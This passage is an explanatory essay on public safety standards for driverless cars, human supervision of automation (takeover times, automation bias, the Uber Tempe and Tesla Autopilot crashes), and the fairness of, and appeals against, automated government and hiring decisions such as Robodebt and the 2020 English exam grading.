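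Half the participants would accept about one death a year per 480,000 people from human-driven traffic, but only one per 2 million from driverless traffic. After comparing the groups at several levels of acceptance, the researchers concluded that driverless vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and found a similar ratio of 5.5 for deaths.

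The ratio between the two groups' answers is more believable than the death rates they said they would accept. China's actual road death rate was about 90 times higher than the rate half the participants said they would accept from human drivers, yet people there still use the roads. Both groups probably understated what they would tolerate, and comparing their answers removes some of that error.

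Fear may not be the main reason for the stricter standard. In another study, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with a taxi driver or in a driverless car, both with the average safety record of human drivers. The students found the risk less acceptable in the driverless car, and lower trust, rather than fear or dread, statistically accounted for the difference. In a further study, both lower trust and stronger negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride.

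Another possible reason is that people compare the car with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would buy one. They wanted the same before such cars were allowed on public roads, where their own driving skill is much less relevant.

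Suppose a driver believes her risk of a crash is half the average. If the average risk is 100, she puts her own at 50. A driverless car that is 20% safer than average has a risk of 80, so she thinks it is 1.6 times as dangerous as driving herself (80 ÷ 50). It would have to be 50% safer than average to match the risk she assigns herself. If she is actually an average driver, switching would cut her risk by 20%, although she expects it to rise by 60%.

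Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans, and the median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. To someone with that belief, a driverless car 10% safer than average would seem about 2.6 times as dangerous as their own driving. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in such a car.

That survey probably exaggerates overconfidence because its scale did not let people rate themselves below average. Most drivers can also be safer than average if a few reckless ones cause a large share of crashes, but only half can be safer than the median driver. In a second survey, the researchers asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%.

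In both surveys, people who rated their own driving higher also demanded more of the car, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. To test whether it did, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,925 people in May 2018. They told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. On average, those who were told this thought they were safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the control group. They also demanded less of a human driver who might give them a ride, but their demands of a driverless car did not change significantly. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the resistance to driverless cars than the arithmetic suggests.

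Everyone in this experiment imagined being a passenger. On average, they wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Lack of control over the steering can't fully explain this difference either, because a passenger steers neither vehicle. She can, however, ask a human driver to slow down, and she knows that the driver would be hurt in a crash too.

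### The cost of waiting

Strict safety demands can cause deaths if they keep a safer car off the road. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the American research organisation RAND, makes this argument based on a 2017 study by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modelled 500 scenarios for how driverless cars might spread and improve, and compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

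According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, releasing autonomous vehicles early would save more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions in the short term and in every combination of conditions in the long term. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and experience on the road would help them improve.

A simplified example shows the appeal of this policy and the difficulty with it. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer do half the driving instead. They would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would mean 20,000 more deaths. But crashes involving driverless cars would still kill 18,000 people a year, and the public would hear about them. Nobody could identify the 2,000 people who had survived because of the cars. A backlash could then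 stop the programme before the cars improved.

*Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to new technologies while doing too little about voluntary risks such as driving. On that view, the backlash would be a mistake that governments should try to prevent. However, a count of lives saved doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. A passenger accepts some danger in return for the trip, but a cyclist next to the car is exposed to danger without agreeing to it or getting a ride. It seems fair to demand more safety from people who impose a risk on others than from people who take one themselves.

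Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by relatives of crash victims and people seriously injured in crashes, proposed such a standard in June 2026. Its *Safety First, Always* would require driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial use, and no worse in any environment where they operate. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group argues that matching human drivers is too low a standard because they kill tens of thousands of people a year.

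The rule about individual environments matters because an average can hide a dangerous place. Suppose a fleet drives 96% of its miles at 4% of the human crash rate, and the other 4% in one district at 150% of the human rate. If human drivers crash equally often in both areas, the fleet is about ten times safer than they are on average, but people in that district are worse off.

Andrew Miller, who supports the proposal and contributed to it, points out in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that the rule would be hard to enforce. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles of driving, so a small district would take far too long to produce enough data. He suggests judging each area by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving instead. He also notes that the plan would allow supervised pilots at lower safety levels, such as twice as safe as human drivers, which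 would reduce the harm from waiting.

Human drivers also impose risks on cyclists who never agreed to them. If driverless cars are safer for a cyclist than the drivers they replace, keeping the cars off the road exposes the cyclist to more of this risk. The fairness argument therefore supports the tenfold requirement less well than it supports the rule that no area should become more dangerous. The best case for the tenfold requirement may be practical, since Miller cites Waymo's reported crash figures as evidence that at least one company can already meet it.

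### Two percentile points

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Their later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, describes a way to make people more willing to use one. The researchers asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, as percentiles from 1 to 100, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. Participants could rely on their own judgement or use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

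When participants had to accept a model's forecasts about 20 students unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could instead overrule the model completely for 10 of the students, 73% did. Participants given either option made more accurate forecasts overall because more of them used the model.

The researchers then reduced how much people could adjust the model. In a study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by 2. Allowing a two-percentile adjustment therefore raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, even though so small a change can make little difference when the typical error is 17.5 percentiles.

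If people had cared only about accuracy, those who thought they could beat the model should still have relied on themselves, since changing its forecasts by two percentiles would give them little room to correct it. Many people therefore seem to have wanted a say in the forecast. Accuracy could explain part of the effect, because someone who thought the model was about as good as herself might choose it if she could improve it even slightly. But then letting people make larger changes should have led noticeably more of them to choose the model.

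Participants did not use all the control they had. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 changed them by 1.33. In another study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and kept more confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

More control did not always lead to better results. When 1,040 people predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, those who could overrule half the model's forecasts were much more likely to choose the model than those who couldn't change any, but they did no better overall. Some made large changes that reduced their accuracy. Allowing only small changes worked better because it satisfied people without reducing accuracy much.

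A driverless car could offer similarly limited choices, such as a gentler driving style or a larger gap to the car in front. These might make passengers more willing to ride, but a forecasting experiment can't show that they would, and a bad forecast doesn't injure anyone. Whether real human control makes a vehicle safer is a separate question. A company could also deceive passengers by giving them a button mainly to make them feel in control. The robotaxi riders who trusted the technology but still wanted manual control in an emergency were asking for the power to change what the car does. A choice of driving style would not give them that power, and it would give the cyclist outside no say.

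## Does keeping a person in the loop make automation safer?

Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless vehicle if something went wrong. Whether that would protect them depends on how alert, informed and practised they are when they take over. Since the early 1980s, researchers have found that automation tends to make people less alert, less informed and less practised.

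*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem automation creates for operators of industrial plants. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people bad at both.

Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators also need time to learn what a plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their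 shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

People also find it hard to monitor an automated system. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The half hour is a rough guide, because attention fades gradually and some tasks hold it longer than others. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

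A more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to pay attention. Suppose a machine fails once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine failures in ten, so that one accident happens every 10,000 hours. If engineers make the machine five times more reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half the failures, there is still one accident every 10,000 hours. A machine that failed only once every 50,000 hours would be safer than either arrangement, even with nobody watching. The danger is greatest when a machine is reliable enough that its supervisor stops paying close attention, but still fails often enough to need one.

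Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of supervisors would never acquire the skills that those of her day relied on, which they had gained by running plants by hand. Similarly, most people who now supervise a car's driver assistance learned to drive without it.

### Noticing and understanding

Engineers use the term situation awareness for what an operator needs to know. Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used definition, divided it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver may see brake lights ahead, realise that the traffic is stopping and expect the truck behind to have trouble stopping.

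In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with a program called an expert system. The researchers compared five levels of control: the person decided by hand, the program gave advice, it acted with the person's consent, it acted unless the person vetoed it, or it decided everything. When the program then failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, an effect called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A later analysis of the experiment found a rank correlation of −0.84 between the amount of automation and situation awareness, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every step up in automation.

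Understanding suffered more than perception. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies this result to drivers who only monitor a car: they may notice individual details but understand less about how the situation is changing. A camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road therefore can't show that she is ready to drive.

Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with a loop of information, whereas engineers had originally meant a loop of control. A person can be in one loop without being in the other. A driver looking at her phone can brake but doesn't know that she needs to. Someone watching the car's cameras from an office may see the danger but have no way to stop the car.

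People can also perform poorly when they have to do every part of a task themselves. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students play a simulation at ten levels of automation. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate as many as they could before the boxes arrived. They eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to devise the strategy, but they let the most boxes through when they had no help.

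A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, found a trade-off between performance in normal operation and recovery from failure. It calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell as the machine took over more of the task.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
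| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result could be due to chance. The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure comes from at most six experiments.

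These correlations give the direction of an effect but not its size, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how many seconds or accidents to expect. Most participants were also students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, where technology behaves in ways that a laboratory doesn't reproduce. The basic trade-off still seems credible, because it matches what Bainbridge described in real plants. The case for leaving some decisions to the operator is stronger than the case for any particular level of automation.

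### When the adviser is wrong

A supervisor can fail even when the machine only gives advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it. It leads people to miss problems the system doesn't flag and to follow bad recommendations despite good evidence against them.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that alerted them to most events but missed a few. They responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, while students with no computer responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Every student had gauges that showed what was happening, so those with the computer apparently checked them less carefully.

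Expertise helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

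This seems to contradict the research on algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned a good model after seeing it make mistakes. The results may differ because the researchers in the forecasting experiments showed participants each error, whereas a supervisor has to find the errors herself and has no reason to lose trust if she misses them.

### Ninety metres

At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres a second, so it covers 90 metres if the driver needs three seconds to take over. If she then brakes hard on a dry road, the car needs roughly another 65 metres to stop.

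Researchers usually measure takeover time in driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It therefore doesn't include any time the driver then needs to make the car safe.

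*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest set of measurements, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s | 91 m |
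| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 76 m |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 108 m |

A long takeover time isn't necessarily bad, and a very quick response may be a panicked swerve. Drivers who have more time tend to use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, and the longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

The averages probably understate how long people take to respond in ordinary driving. People responded about a second faster the second time they met a takeover situation, and most of the studies tested each person more than once. The averages also left out drivers who didn't respond at all. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the typical one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who has fallen asleep, and warn against using their averages to decide how much notice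 is safe.

Takeover times from real cars look better. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. Those drivers were testing the cars, so they were probably paying attention to the road and expecting trouble, unlike a commuter watching a film.

In the studies Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Seven seconds is a common choice, but drivers given seven seconds often have a poor grasp of what is happening around them. If the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. The reviewers therefore suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a safety margin.

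However, no car can always give that much notice. At 108 km/h, a car must recognise a problem 450 metres away to give a 15-second warning. It can do that when it approaches the end of a mapped motorway, but not when a child runs into the road. In that case the car has to brake by itself, even if a person is supposed to be supervising it.

### Nineteen minutes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

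The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres a second, so she was more than 100 metres away. But she was outside a crosswalk, and the software did not account for pedestrians there. It kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

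Even then the system did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. According to the agency's preliminary report, as described in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), the car was going 39 mph at impact, and Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. METRO Magazine reported that Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

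This left the operator to do any emergency braking. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour, and was looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. Although her job was to supervise the car, she was in practice out of the loop. She looked up about a second before the crash and touched the steering wheel just before the impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators too weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

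The Uber case shows how a company can make a system more dangerous by relying on a human supervisor, though it doesn't show that supervisors are useless. Uber could justify switching off two automatic safeguards because a person was there to brake, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Afterwards, it went back to two and left the Volvo's braking system on.

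### A third of the blame

The operator in Tempe was a paid employee testing an experimental car, but a similar failure a year later involved an ordinary owner using a feature he had bought. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

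McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, since he wasn't watching the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

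Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026. In a brief filed that July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also wants the verdict thrown out, partly because it believes the law should not require carmakers to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

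If the verdict stands, it will weaken a common defence by companies that sell Level 2 systems, which is that the driver agreed to supervise. The jury accepted that McGee was mostly to blame, but it also held Tesla partly responsible for a crash that his supervision should have prevented. One jury's decision doesn't bind other courts, so the appeal may matter more to other companies than the verdict did.

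### The moral crumple zone

People like the Uber operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that public accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had confused them.

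The legal aftermath in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that the public assigns blame similarly. Participants blamed the human more than the machine when both made mistakes.

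The operator was still partly responsible, because her job was to watch the road and she could have put the phone away. Elish's idea is most useful for asking what else should have happened. People who design a system around constant human attention, knowing that attention fades, also make a predictable mistake. The Florida jury divided the blame in roughly this way, which suggests that a moral crumple zone isn't inevitable.

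In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee such algorithms and found that the policies mostly relied on abilities people don't have. Research on automation bias suggests that officials often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and may override correct advice. Green argued that these policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it causes harm.

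Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If it relied on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the overseers could do the job, and the public could review that evidence before the system went into use. Putting the burden of proof on the agency seems sensible, although good evidence may be hard to get for a new system. Testing supervisors on rare failures is slow, and simulated failures may be easier to catch than real ones because people expect them.

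### Time, information, authority and practice

Human oversight can still work in some cases. Bainbridge thought a person could handle a failure well if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system. By this test, a bank employee with an afternoon to review a loan refusal is in a much better position than a driver with two seconds to brake.

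The person also needs to know that something is wrong. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge recommended that machines fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot had not noticed the problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. In cars, warnings that drivers can hear or feel shorten takeover times, while a purely visual warning is easy to miss.

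A person overseeing an automated system needs real as well as formal authority to overrule it. An employee who may overrule an algorithm, but has to explain to her manager only when she disagrees with it, will probably learn to agree. She will probably also learn to agree if she has too many cases to read properly.

Practice is the hardest condition to meet. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them in simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training to cover general strategies rather than specific responses. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Running it by hand probably kept the operators in practice.

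Airlines can require their pilots to train for emergencies in simulators. Car owners usually get no such training before they supervise a Level 2 system, and nobody tests them afterwards. A steering wheel gives them the authority to take over, but they have some of the shortest deadlines for doing so and some of the least preparation.

### Help from a distance

Robotaxis avoid the takeover problem because no one has to take over within seconds. If a car comes across something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can slow down or stop and request remote assistance.

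Remote assistants advise a car, whereas remote drivers steer and brake it from a distance. Waymo's remote assistance staff see views from the car's cameras and a map of what it has detected. They may answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car still makes the decision. They do not watch every car continuously, and they cannot normally steer one around a pedestrian. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, they are much more in the loop of information than in the loop of control.

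Remote assistance is a better use of people than asking them to watch an uneventful road. The car sends a specific question when it needs an answer, and it can usually wait. But this depends on the software detecting when it can't interpret a situation. In Tempe, Uber's software never settled on a classification for what its sensors had detected, yet the car continued at nearly full speed. A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer, and the software may not detect the error.

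Companies used to disclose very little about these staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed that relying on them can cause delays. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The blackout caused a surge in such requests, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited for a reply.

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines, which led senators to ask about security and communication delays. Waymo later wrote to Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

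That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. If each car needed a minute of help every hour, on average 50 of the 70 assistants would be busy, and most cars would get a quick answer. If a blackout made 1,000 cars ask at once, each assistant would have about 14 requests, and the last cars would wait nearly a quarter of an hour. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap. A single robotaxi can usually stop at the side of a quiet street with little disruption, but many stopping at junctions in the same blackout can cause serious disruption.

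## Why do people want to question and appeal automated decisions?

A loan applicant can't supervise the computer that assesses her. If it rejects her application, she can only ask why and appeal. She may want to do so because the computer could be wrong, but research on courts and workplaces, much of it older than automated decisions, suggests that people would want to be able to question and appeal decisions even if the system rarely made mistakes.

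### Being heard

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied it in the 1970s with mock disputes. In some, the two sides presented their own evidence, and in others an investigator gathered it for the judge. Participants generally thought it fairer to present their own evidence, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that presenting evidence lets people influence a verdict they must leave to someone else.

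The chance to change a decision can't be the only reason people want to question it. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a target for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything rated the procedure as less fair than those who spoke in time did, but fairer than those who never spoke did. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that being heard also shows people that an authority takes them seriously.

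In 1984, Tyler looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had recently dealt with the police or courts. People who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept the outcome, even when it went against them. Someone who already respects the police may remember an encounter more kindly, so the interviews can't fully separate cause from effect. Tyler interviewed about half of the residents again a year later, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

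### Managers and algorithms

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) tested whether people judge a machine's procedure differently from a person's. Each of 228 Americans read a short story about a worker or job applicant. A manager made the decision in some versions of the story, and an algorithm made the same decision in others. Participants rated how fair the decision was from 1 to 7.

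| Decision | Fairness when a manager decided | Fairness when an algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine part a factory worker should check | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| When to call a barista in to work | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Which job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| How well a call-centre worker performs | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences for the factory and the café could be due to chance, but those for hiring and evaluation were large. Lee had expected the algorithm to seem fairer at hiring and evaluation because it applies the same rules to everyone, without favouritism. Some participants gave that reason, but more thought an algorithm would search for keywords and miss qualities that are hard to measure, or would misjudge a worker's tone of voice.

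Participants rated both versions of the café story poorly because the barista got only a few hours' notice. They objected to the decision itself, and it made little difference who made it.

On average, fewer than 30 people read each version of a story, and they were judging someone else's treatment rather than their own. Lee also ran the experiment in 2016, when people had more reason than they do now to doubt that software could understand a phone call. But later research on government decisions had similar results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much a human was involved in decisions about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated decisions fairest when a human stayed heavily involved but used a machine's predictions, and least fair when the machine decided alone.

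People are more open to automated decisions when they expect humans to be prejudiced. In 2021, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore about who should decide which COVID-19 patients got treatment first. Reminding participants of racial or economic inequality in medical outcomes made them more favourable to an algorithm. Participants in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) considered existing human decisions about both hiring and bail unfair on average. But an algorithm trained on past human decisions can repeat their prejudices, so people who prefer algorithms may be wrong to expect less prejudice from them.

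### What job seekers chose

Most of these experiments don't show whether people value an appeal for its own sake or because it corrects errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to find out by varying the procedure and the error rate separately. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather face. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

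| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
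| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Participants valued an appeal about equally whatever the system's error rate, even though a qualified applicant was three times as likely to need one in the worst system as in the best. They had noticed the error rates, since they strongly preferred accurate systems. This makes it less likely that people value appeals only for correcting mistakes. However, the study can't rule out another explanation, that participants doubted a company with so many errors would run a good appeal.

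Participants also cared surprisingly little about the stage at which a human was involved. When AI screens applicants first, the human reviewer never sees the applications it rejects and so cannot correct wrongful rejections. Yet participants preferred the version in which a human sees every application by only 3 percentage points, and this preference did not grow as errors became more common. Many people seem to want a human somewhere in the process without considering whether that human would ever see their case.

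These were hypothetical choices, and the appeals cost nothing and took no time. Real applicants may also put up with systems they dislike. About 8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people had wrongly received. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held yearly figures. When someone didn't supply old payslips, the system often divided their annual income evenly across the year.

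Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was unemployed. The system spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so she could receive a demand for repayment.

Staff used to investigate such discrepancies, for instance by contacting employers. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to prove they owed nothing. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that officials went ahead with the averaging even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not fit the law. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won because averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court, but it continued the averaging.

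The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

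The software did simple division correctly, but officials had chosen an unlawful rule. Automation let them apply it to far more people than their staff could have investigated by hand.

### Childcare benefits and exam grades

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims by risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. A claim could score higher if the applicant was not a Dutch national. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly, so they could hardly judge whether the score was justified.

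The model was used to select whom to investigate, but a rule made the consequences ruinous. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove a small part of her childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, so a gap of a few hundred euros could create a debt of more than ten thousand. In one of the best-known cases, officials stopped payments to some 300 families without needing an algorithm, because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

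Appeals failed too. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair blamed ministers, parliament and the tax authority, as well as the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The affair pushed tens of thousands of parents into debt or other serious trouble. The government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has cost billions of euros.

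In 2020, England cancelled exams because of the pandemic and had to grade students without them. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a model that gave the estimates little or no weight. The model assigned grades to the ranked students based largely on their school's past results, so an outstanding student at a school that rarely got top grades could easily miss out on one. Students in small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they had more small classes.

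The model set nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide most university places, below the teachers' estimates. Nobody checked its grades against students' work, and students could not appeal directly against their place in the ranking. The government abandoned the model's lower grades four days after publishing the results, but some students had already lost university places.

Ofqual had built the model partly because the education secretary told it to keep the overall pattern of grades close to that of earlier years. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in a 2021 review that any statistical model would have struggled to win public confidence in the circumstances. A better model could have made the grades somewhat more accurate, but it couldn't have determined how a student would have done in an exam she never sat.

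### The legal right to object

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a ban with exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with a person's explicit consent. In both these cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

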